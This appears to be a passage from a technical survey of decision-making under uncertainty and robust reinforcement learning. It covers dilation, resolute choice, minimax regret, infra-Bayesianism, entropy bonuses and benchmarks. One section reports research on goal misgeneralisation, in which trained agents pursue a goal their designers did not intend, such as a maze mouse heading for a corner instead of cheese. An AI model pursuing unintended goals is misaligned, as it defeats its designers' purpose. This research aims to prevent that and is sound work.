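The theorem assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that getting the information changes neither the available actions nor how much the agent values each outcome. Learning the end of a detective novel before reading it isn't free in this sense, because it spoils the book. Good's reasoning also explains why, in the off-switch game, a machine unsure of its goal can gain by letting a human decide whether to switch it off.

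### When information widens the range

Good's theorem can fail for an agent that considers the worst case. Suppose someone tosses two coins out of sight. Coin X is fair, and coin Y lands heads with an unknown probability q between 0 and 1. The agent can buy a bet for 0.4 that pays 1 if X lands heads. Before deciding, it can learn for free whether the coins match.

Whatever q is, the bet has an expected gain of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 without the information, and the coins match with probability one half. But if they match, X is heads exactly when Y is, so the probability that X landed heads becomes q, and if they differ, it becomes 1 − q. Learning whether the coins match therefore turns a probability of one half into a range from 0 to 1. The worst-case value of the bet becomes −0.4, so the agent declines it.

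The agent can foresee that it will decline the bet and get 0 if it looks, but buy the bet and expect 0.1 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 to stay ignorant.

This widening of a probability range after every possible answer is called dilation, and *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when it occurs. It happens here because the answer ties a coin whose odds the agent knows to one whose odds it doesn't. The agent can't easily avoid dilation by choosing a different set of priors. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) notes that anyone who accepts that fair coins exist and insists on never facing dilation must give up nontrivial ranges of probability.

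Dilation is harmless when it doesn't change the decision. If q lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the bet's worst-case value is still at least 0.05 after either answer, so the agent buys it and has no reason to avoid looking. The same information is useful if q lies between 0.7 and 1, because the agent can buy when the coins match and decline when they differ. That plan has a worst-case value of 0.15, compared with 0.1 for buying without looking.

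Good's proof fails because the agent uses a different prior in each column of the table. It declines after a match because q might be 0, and declines after a mismatch because q might be 1. No single value of q justifies declining in both cases. If the agent knew q, looking would be worth at least 0.1, so under every prior in the set, looking is at least as good as not looking.

Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee whose members each hold one prior. Each member would welcome the evidence if they alone could choose afterwards. But if the committee will judge each option by its most pessimistic member's estimate, all the members can agree that it is better not to look at the evidence.

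### Restoring consistency at a cost

Epstein and Schneider's condition removes the conflict by enlarging the set. We make the set rectangular by letting the adversary choose the probability that X landed heads separately after each answer. It can then choose 0 after both a match and a mismatch, which no single q allows. X then never lands heads, so the bet's worst-case value is −0.4 even before the agent hears the answer. The agent declines the bet from the start, values the opportunity at 0, and won't pay to avoid the answer.

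Good's argument works again for any set of this kind. After each answer, the action with the best worst case does at least as well in the worst case as any action the agent could have fixed in advance. Because the adversary chooses separately after each answer, a fixed action's overall worst-case value is the worst-case average of its worst-case values after the answers. Looking therefore can't lower the agent's worst-case value.

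The drawback is that the agent turns down a favourable bet on a coin it knows to be fair, only because it expects to hear whether this coin matches another. If it did not expect to hear this, it could keep the probability of heads at one half and accept the bet. An engineer who enlarges an uncertainty set to make planning easier can cause the same loss, as happened at the hub when the adversary could close an exit after seeing the agent's choice. The resulting agent is consistent, but it guards against a combination of probabilities that the engineer had good reason to exclude.

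### A rule that permits looking

Bradley and Steele reject the worst-case rule, but they keep the agent's original set of priors and still have it reason backwards from later choices. They prefer a rule that lets the agent take any action unless some alternative has higher expected utility under every prior in the set.

After either answer about the coins, the bet's expected gain ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, and declining gives 0. Neither choice is better under every prior, so the rule permits both. The agent therefore doesn't know before looking what it will do afterward, and looking has several possible values under each prior. If q is 1, for example, the four combinations of later choices have average values of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. Not looking is worth 0.1, which is within the range of these values, so the rule permits the agent to look or not to look.

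Bradley and Steele prove that their rule always permits an agent to accept free evidence. For each prior, the possible later choices include the ones that this prior would recommend. By Good's theorem, those choices are worth at least as much under that prior as not looking at the evidence, so not looking can never be better under every prior.

This is a weaker guarantee than Good's, since the agent may still pay to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors can do better. A rule that ranks all options, as the worst-case rule does, must violate the independence axiom. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. If it first learns that C is no longer possible, it will choose A, although it wanted the mixture containing B, so it would pay not to learn. In the coin example, A is declining after a match,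 B is buying after a match, and C is buying after a mismatch.

The permissive rule also gives less guidance. In Miao and Wang's example, buying at 150 is worth 5 and waiting is worth between 4 and 8, so the rule allows either. It avoids an unreasonable requirement to stay ignorant, but it doesn't determine when to invest.

### Planning the whole sequence in advance

Another reply keeps the worst-case rule but applies it once, to complete plans. According to Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, McClennen, Machina and Gauthier hold that a rational agent should be resolute, meaning that it should choose the best plan from its present point of view and then follow it, even if its preferences change.

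An agent that will learn whether the coins match has four simple plans. The table gives their values before the agent learns the answer.

| Plan | Value for a given q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |
| Buy only if the coins match | 0.5 (q − 0.4) | −0.2 |
| Buy only if the coins differ | 0.5 (0.6 − q) | −0.2 |

The resolute agent chooses to buy regardless of what it learns. It loses nothing by observing the information, because it can still follow the plan it would have followed without it. It also keeps the favourable bet that the rectangular planner gives up.

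Ye proves a more general result, which also covers choices between better and worse evidence. For a given decision, a more informative source lets the agent carry out every plan that a less informative one does. For example, an agent whose forecast is right 90% of the time can reproduce the behaviour of one who follows a forecast that is right 80% of the time, by following its own forecast with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite otherwise. Adding plans can't make the best plan worse, so a resolute agent never has a reason to prefer less evidence, even under decision rules for which Good's theorem fails.

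The objection to resolution is that it may require the agent to act against its current judgement. Once the agent hears that the coins match, buying has a worst-case value of −0.4 and declining has a value of 0. Ye cites Seidenfeld and Maher as defending the opposing view, that the agent need not follow its earlier plans and should treat each decision as the start of a new problem. Bradley and Steele agree with Seidenfeld and Maher, and compare a sensible planner to Odysseus, who would rather stay on his ship untied but has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he will do when he hears the sirens.

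The robust objective in the opening section is resolute in this sense because it evaluates each policy once, against an adversary who picks a single kernel at the start. An agent that computes its policy this way and never revises it will buy the bet after either answer. If it instead updates every kernel in its set after each observation and then replans, it will decline the bet, and it would have paid not to hear the answer.

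## Less pessimistic rules: regret, averaging and infra-Bayesianism

Whether a planner keeps its options open or retreats to safety depends on its decision rule as well as its uncertainty set. Suppose the set contains two kernels. A hub is worth 1 under the first, where all its exits work, and 0 under the second, where they all fail. A refuge is worth 0.3 under both.

A maximin planner compares the worst values, 0 for the hub and 0.3 for the refuge, and picks the refuge. A planner that averages over the kernels picks the hub if the first kernel has probability above 0.3.

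### Minimax regret

A policy's regret under a kernel is how much less it earns than the best policy for that kernel. A minimax-regret planner picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to Leonard Savage's 1951 work.

| Choice | Regret, first kernel | Regret, second kernel | Largest regret | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
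| Hub | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Refuge | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The regret planner picks the hub because going there when the exits are broken gives a regret of 0.3, while avoiding it when they work gives 0.7. It can reduce its expected regret to 0.21 under either kernel by going to the hub with probability 0.7. Randomising doesn't help the maximin planner, since any chance of going to the hub lowers its worst-case value.

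If the regret planner cannot randomise, it switches from the hub to the refuge once the refuge is worth more than 0.5. The maximin planner would choose the refuge even if it were worth only 0.01.

Adding an action can also reverse a regret planner's choice between two others. Suppose the planner can also choose a bunker, worth 0 under the first kernel and 0.9 under the second. The hub's largest regret rises from 0.3 to 0.9, because the bunker is now the best choice under the second kernel. The refuge's largest regret stays at 0.7 and the bunker's is 1, so a planner who cannot randomise now picks the refuge. An extra action never lowers the robust value, but here it raises the smallest regret the planner can guarantee.

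*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* calls regret rules "inherently optimistic" because they balance a decision's best case against its worst. It proposes instead comparing a decision's worst-case cost with that of the best robust decision for the same amount of uncertainty. By that standard, when both kernels are possible, the refuge has zero regret and the hub has a regret of 0.3.

### Between the average and the worst case

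Several other objectives use probabilities but give bad outcomes extra weight. In one common version, a soft-robust planner maximises a weighted sum of a policy's average and worst values over the uncertainty set, though some researchers use the term for plain averaging over the set. A percentile planner fixes a confidence level, such as 90%, and maximises the value that a policy reaches with at least that probability over the kernels. A risk-averse planner uses the distribution of returns and may, for example, maximise the average of the worst fifth of outcomes, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk.

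The table applies these rules to the hub and the refuge, where q is the probability of the first kernel.

| Rule | Picks the hub if |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, without randomising | always |
| Average | q > 0.3 |
| Soft-robust, half average and half worst case | q > 0.6 |
| Average of the worst fifth | q > 0.86 |
| Percentile, 90% confidence | q ≥ 0.9 |
| Maximin | never |

Unlike the other rules, risk aversion also applies to luck under a known kernel. If the planners knew that a fair coin decided whether the exits worked, every other planner in the table would value the hub at 0.5 and choose it. The risk-averse planner would still value it at 0, the average of its worst fifth of outcomes.

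Grand-Clément includes risk-averse MDPs among the models connected to robust ones. For a single choice, the risk-averse criterion that averages the worst fifth of outcomes equals the worst-case expectation when an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to five. Like the KL adversary, this adversary can only reweight outcomes that are already possible.

### When one kernel defeats every policy

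If we add a third kernel under which every policy earns 0, the hub, the refuge and doing nothing all have a worst value of 0, so a maximin planner is indifferent between them. The regret planner's choice does not change, because no policy has any regret under the third kernel.

This difference matters in unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A teacher program generates levels, such as mazes, to train a student agent. A teacher that minimises the student's reward can wall off the goal in every maze, so the student earns nothing whatever it does and learns nothing. Maximising the student's regret instead removes this incentive, because regret is zero in an unsolvable maze.

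According to *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), a teacher that maximises regret arguably favours the simplest levels that the student cannot yet solve, under certain assumptions. One reason is discounting. With γ = 0.95, the student's regret is 0.77 if it fails a maze whose shortest solution takes five steps, but only 0.08 if the shortest solution takes fifty. The teacher therefore begins with short mazes and moves to longer ones as the student improves. If training reaches an equilibrium, the student has a minimax-regret policy.

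Regret is hard to measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is intractable to find in complex environments, so practical methods use rough substitutes. An alternative is to favour levels that the student solves sometimes but not always. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem worsens as the environment gets larger. Their measure did better in experiments.

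### Regret and goal misgeneralisation

Training on high-regret levels can also prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

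Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most α below the highest possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of that highest average, it can produce this mouse whenever ε is at least α.

Minimax regret rules this out. A mouse that sees the whole maze could act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore on average over any mix of mazes it is later deployed in. The guarantee covers only mazes that the teacher could generate, and it assumes that the reward in them reflects the designers' goal. Maximin gives no such guarantee if some mazes have a low best return. For example, if the set includes one unsolvable maze, the cheese-seeker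 and the corner-seeker both have a worst return of 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. They compared domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, with two methods that keep the levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest. One of these, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of those levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with domain randomisation kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. With both regret-based methods, agents learned to seek the cheese when it was elsewhere in only 1%. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible return exactly, it avoided the problem in all three worlds at every nonzero fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000.

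The third world concerns options more directly. The agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was close to optimal. In test levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, agents trained by domain randomisation collected too many keys, as if having options were valuable in itself. ACCEL with exact returns corrected this. With estimated returns, it did worse than domain randomisation, because the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance in levels with many keys, so ACCEL underestimated the agent's regret there.

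*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines more broadly whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar environments. It evaluates agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 such environments each. It does not address regret specifically.

### Breaking ties with best-effort policies

Minimax regret can leave a planner indifferent too. An agent that cannot tell which of the first two kernels it faces cannot reduce its largest expected regret below 0.21. If it also needlessly loses 0.2 in another level, correcting that mistake does not change its largest regret.

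Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that minimax-regret training stalls. Once the student reaches the regret bound in every level, the teacher generates only levels where the student's regret cannot fall further. Their refinement keeps the minimax-regret guarantee but continues to improve the policy in other levels.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar tie-breaker for maximin. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Among the policies with the best worst case, the tie-breaker selects those that are best-effort.

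In their example, an agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach a state with a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. But the second action is better for every positive ξ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, its value is 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first action. A planner that maximizes only the worst-case value might choose either.

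Abate and colleagues prove that such policies always exist when the adversary's choices at different states are independent. They also give an algorithm that needs little more computation than ordinary robust planning.

With only the first two kernels, this tie-breaker would not change the choice between the hub and the refuge, because the refuge has the better worst case. When the third kernel is added, the tie-breaker rules out doing nothing, which earns 0 under every kernel. It still allows both the hub and the refuge, since each is better under one of the kernels. To choose between them, the planner needs a way to weigh the first kernel against the second.

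### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, combines maximin with averaging. It is meant to address a weakness in Bayesian learning, whose strongest guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. But no agent can hold an exact model of a world that contains itself and other systems at least as complex as it is.

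An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of coin tosses might specify that every second toss lands heads, with no restriction on the others. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses:

value of π = Σ w(h) × min over P in h of R(π, P)

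Here w(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h, and R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under P. The rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian averaging if each hypothesis contains one distribution, and to maximin if there is only one hypothesis.

Suppose the agent gives weight c to the hypothesis that the first kernel holds, and weight 1 − c to the hypothesis that either of the first two kernels might hold. The hub is then worth c and the refuge 0.3, so the agent picks the hub if c is above 0.3.

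Making the second hypothesis more pessimistic can make this agent bolder. If that hypothesis also allows the third kernel, its worst case is 0 for every policy, so only the first hypothesis affects the choice. The agent then picks the hub however small c is, whereas a pure maximin planner would be indifferent.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* how an infra-Bayesian agent updates its hypotheses. When an observation rules out some branches, the agent keeps an extra number with each distribution for the value that its plan would have earned in those branches, whereas a Bayesian agent discards them.

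In the previous section's coin example, a worst-case planner that updated each prior separately would decline a favourable bet after hearing whether two coins matched. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent plans to buy the bet after either answer, and then hears that the coins match. If the second coin lands heads with probability q, buying contributes 0.5(q − 0.4) in this branch, and the amount carried over from the other branch is 0.5(0.6 − q). These add up to 0.1 for every q. Declining would leave only the amount carried over, which could be as low as −0.2, so the agent buys as planned.

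The rule thus builds resolute choice into the agent's updated beliefs, and critics of resolute choice could object to it on the same grounds.

### Learning what can be learned

The main objection to worst-case rules is that the worst case is often a poor guide to action. Anyone could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that is no reason to choose a policy by how well it does in that event.

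Proponents of infra-Bayesianism reply that their agent is pessimistic only about things it cannot learn. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. If a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the agent can learn the bias and bet accordingly. But if something unknown to the agent can change the bias before every toss, past tosses don't help it predict the next one, and it plans for the worst.

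*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes this reply more precise. In its framework, the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and nature may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, possibly depending on what has happened so far. Regret here is the agent's shortfall from the maximin value of the true hypothesis, so the agent isn't penalised for missing gains it could not have guaranteed.

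More than one hypothesis can be true at once. If "the hub is worth at least 0" and "the hub is worth at least 0.9" both hold, an agent with low regret earns nearly 0.9 or more on average. The agent can therefore take advantage of a favourable environment, as long as some hypothesis in its class describes what makes the environment favourable.

Appel and Kosoy's estimation method resembles a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. If the hypothesis is true, its bettor profits when the market's forecasts lie far from what the hypothesis allows. A pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate reward. The market sets its forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit reliably for long. The forecasts therefore become consistent with the true hypotheses and do not remain too optimistic.

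Robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps have a proven regret bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds if nature has some permitted behaviour under which the expected total reward from any point in an episode is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Reducing the average shortfall tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes under the new bound, compared with 1,000 times as many under the old one.

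This agent avoids the curse of support shift, described in the section on distributionally robust learning, because it learns in the same environment in which it earns its reward. A state that never occurs there cannot reduce its reward. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a simpler case, a type of bandit problem. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and learns from the results. In the paper's version, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome of each arm.

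The basic algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes consistent with past results, and plays the arm whose worst case in that region is best. It enlarges the region when an arm's results fall outside it, which it needs to do only a logarithmic number of times. Its regret grows as T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving this to √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

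Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the general form of a triangle) or the ball of arms with a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. In another constructed problem, planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner alone would not make infra-Bayesian learning practical.

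### A test with trapped arms

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state.

In one test, the first of two arms pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets both probabilities before each pull. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its worst possible regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents who were certain of particular probabilities. This is weak evidence for maximin specifically, because minimax regret and averaging with a uniform prior also choose the second arm.

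They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects the agent to make. The agent chose optimally, but it already knew the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it had no uncertainty to be pessimistic about.

In the third test, the agent has to choose between reward and safety. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000, while a safe world has no penalty. The infra-Bayesian agent puts a prior on which arm is the 0.7 arm, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that maximise expected reward.

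| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | Share of runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The figures imply that the trap is triggered on about 1% of pulls and that a run lasts about 100 pulls. An agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm then has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the 65% in the third row. The trap lowers the better arm's expected payoff by 10, so a Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid that arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage therefore depends on giving the Bayesian agent a prior below 4% in a world that is almost certainly risky.

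In the mostly safe setting, a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times out of 100. It used what it learned about the payoffs to avoid the better arm, much as a maximin planner avoids the hub.

This result also weakens the reply that infra-Bayesian agents are pessimistic only about what they cannot learn. The agent could learn whether the world is safe, but only by pulling the arm that might be trapped. If the designers had instead made "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses with prior weights, the agent would have averaged over them like a Bayesian agent, and its behaviour would have depended on the same choice of prior.

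## Experiments with agents trained for changed dynamics

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that avoided an arm that might be trapped, but it had only two arms to choose from. Agents that walk, fly or push objects can respond to uncertain dynamics in more ways, such as keeping away from hazards, varying their routes or staying still. Most experiments record how much reward these agents earn when the dynamics change, with much less detail on where the agents go.

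### Training on the average and training on the worst

Domain randomisation samples new values of physical parameters, such as mass and friction, for each training episode, and trains the agent to maximise its average return. Adversarial training adds a second learner that is trained to lower the agent's return. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and co-authors introduced in 2017, this adversary applies limited forces to the agent's body.

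*Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023) treats adversarial training as a repeated game. In each round, one player picks a policy, and the other sees it and picks a kernel from the uncertainty set that is bad for that policy. When the policy is a table of action probabilities, the shortfall from the best robust value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The proof requires the uncertainty set to be convex, but it doesn't have to be rectangular. Guha's grid-world experiments tested this rate and did not examine the agents' routes.

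The two kinds of training can produce different policies from the same set of environments. Suppose the factory machine's daily breakdown probability under fast running lies between 0 and 0.5%, and γ = 0.99. Running the machine slowly is worth 80. If training draws the probability uniformly and keeps it for the whole episode, "always fast" is worth about 81 on average, so the agent runs the machine fast. An adversary would always choose 0.5%, which reduces the value of "always fast" to about 67, so the agent runs the machine slowly.

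EPOpt falls between average-case and worst-case training, because it trains on the worst fraction of the sampled environments. Domain randomisation also allows less variation in the dynamics than a rectangular uncertainty set, because the parameters stay fixed during each episode.

Early results with deep networks were encouraging. Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, reported that robust training helped agents cope with a much broader range of dynamics. (Their "options" are multi-step skills, not possibilities that the agent keeps open.)

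### The maximum-entropy bound

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. The agent maximises the expected sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of its action choice in the current state, and α sets the size of the bonus. Researchers had long suspected that the bonus made agents robust, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, showed that such an agent maximises a lower bound on a robust objective.

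For an episode of T steps with positive rewards, the bound is

worst-case total reward ≥ T × exp(L + H_total − ε)

Here L is the expected average of log r over the episode, and H_total is the expected total entropy of the actions and next states. Both refer to the training kernel P. The bound covers every kernel P̃ that satisfies

expected sum over steps of log [ Σ P(s′ | s, a′) / P̃(s′ | s, a′) ] ≤ ε

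where the inner sum runs over all actions a′ and next states s′. The ratio is large when P̃ makes a transition much less likely than it was in training. Since ε limits only the expected total, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

The published inequality omits the −ε term and is false without it. Suppose an agent picks uniformly between two actions for ten steps, transitions are deterministic, and every step gives a reward of 1. The total reward is 10 whatever the dynamics, but the published bound would guarantee at least 10,240. A later bound in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) includes the term.

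The result has other limits. To protect a reward r, the agent must train on a different reward, the sum of (log r)/T and a bonus for unpredictable transitions. That bonus has the opposite effect to a KL ball, which favours predictable transitions. Eysenbach and Levine note that their set differs from a KL ball and that maximum-entropy agents may not be robust to the more usual sets. A new wall that blocks a previously possible move also makes the ratio infinite, so the bound doesn't cover a blocked path if the agent ever visits the states beside the wall.

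### Blocked paths and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine trained agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then placed an obstacle in the way. An agent trained without the entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent used many routes, and some of them still reached the goal.

In another task, the agent had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst small displacement of the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither did at larger distances. All the agents did well without disturbances, but when the experimenters instead moved the puck partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with large disturbances.

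The plots show that the maximum-entropy agent moved the puck along varied routes, but both agents started with the same moves available and differed in which ones they used. Choosing routes at random protects an agent when it can't see which one the adversary has closed.

In another test, agents crossed a two-dimensional area in which certain regions carried a large cost. The maximum-entropy agent acted fairly predictably while passing these regions and more randomly afterwards. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle that the standard agent always hit. Adding random noise to the standard agent's actions could also get it past the obstacle, but the noise made it stray into the costly regions. This suggests that the maximum-entropy agent had learned where randomness was safe. However, those regions were already costly in training, so the test does not show that the agent would avoid hazards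 it had not met.

### Random actions and wide coverage

In the shelter from the section on safe sets, an agent can act randomly, with maximum action entropy, and still stay in one state. At a hub, every exit remains available to an agent even if it follows a fixed policy with zero action entropy.

Ashlag and colleagues studied a different bonus, based on the entropy of the states an agent visits, which rewards the agent for spreading out over the environment. This bonus is closer to a measure of access, since an agent can visit only states it can reach, but it still measures where the agent goes rather than where it could go. For example, an agent waiting at a hub gets little credit for exits it never uses.

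Agents trained on an empty grid were tested with large walls, scattered small obstacles or a moved goal. Each bonus had the largest weight that reduced performance in the original environment by less than 5%. The agents with the state-entropy bonus also had some action entropy, to keep training stable.

The state-entropy agents did best when a large wall blocked part of the grid, and also when the goal moved. With scattered obstacles, action entropy alone had a slight advantage. State entropy also did best when a wall blocked the puck's usual path in the pushing task. These results fit the theory that action entropy protects against small local changes, while state entropy protects better against the loss of a whole region. Each comparison used 25 training runs with 200 test episodes per policy. Ashlag and colleagues also plotted 50 routes for each kind of agent in the pushing task. The state-entropy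 agent's routes were more diverse and often went around the wall.

The benefit depends on how the training program estimates state entropy. If it uses only one episode per estimate, an agent can score well by taking the longest possible route to the goal. In a grid of two rows and six columns, such an agent winds through as many cells as it can, but it repeats the same route every time and uses no alternatives. In the pushing task, estimates from a small number of episodes could make state-entropy agents less robust than agents with action entropy alone. Their performance in the original environment hardly changed, so testing them only there would not have revealed the problem.

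Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no entropy bonus can fully replace planning against a set of kernels. Suppose a bonus depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel, and that adding it to the nominal return always gives the robust return. If every step gives the same reward, changing the kernel doesn't change the return, so the bonus must be zero. Since the bonus doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every reward. Entropy bonuses can give useful lower bounds on the robust value, but they cannot reproduce it exactly. They can also make an agent's worst outcomes much worse, because they do not favour routes with predictable returns.

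### A drone with a heavier load

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) directly compares average-case and worst-case training. It introduces RAPO, which is pessimistic in two ways. RAPO keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those where the current policy does badly. Within each simulation, it also gives more weight to low-value next states, using a neural network to estimate how far a KL ball would allow the weights to shift.

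One experiment tested an agent trained for changed dynamics on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to move a payload hanging from a cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test used a 0.5 kg payload on a 1 m cable and doubled the range of random forces. PPO, a standard policy gradient method, served as the baseline.

| Training method | Error in familiar conditions | Error in changed conditions | Crashes in changed conditions |
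|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt (worst sampled environments) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL (adversarial forces) | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO was only 0.1 cm less accurate than PPO in familiar conditions and nearly halved PPO's error in changed ones. Training for bad cases did not always work better than training on the average, since RARL and EPOpt both crashed more often than domain randomisation. The errors exclude flights that crashed, so they understate how badly the less reliable controllers did.

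The crash rates are less certain than the table suggests. Kim and Sreenath say the rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%. A controller that crashed 12% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing 20 flights without a crash.

In the recorded flight paths, RAPO stayed close to the target path with less swinging, while the controller trained with domain randomisation drifted. But the task prescribed the route, so the drone could not choose between a hub and a refuge. In a second task, Kim and Sreenath varied a simulated walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor strength from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. RAPO matched PPO near normal conditions and still earned high returns at the extremes, where PPO's returns collapsed. Kim and Sreenath recorded only returns in this comparison, and not how the walker moved.

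### Benchmarks

Methods are hard to compare when each research group chooses its own disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) provided a common set of environments for disturbing observations, actions, transitions and rewards. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built on this work with 17 robust algorithms and 273 disturbance settings.

The main comparison tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms in 220 settings. Scores run from 0, usually for a random policy, to 100 for a strong reference such as an expert. Both groups scored lower under stronger changes, and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest. For the simulated walking robots, the mildest changes altered gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%.

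Part of the lead comes from the algorithms these methods are built on. Three methods that learn a generative model of the dynamics beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, but beat their own base algorithms by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). The group containing domain randomisation and RARL showed a clearer gain of 6.6 points over its own base algorithms.

Some algorithms outperformed the others under disturbances they were not designed for. Domain randomisation, which is designed for changed dynamics, led under those conditions and also when actions were delayed. A method that trains against false observations also led when the experimenters disturbed actions, though it had about 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for PPO. When several things changed at once, the best algorithm that learns by interacting and the best that learns from recorded data each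 fell below half their normal score.

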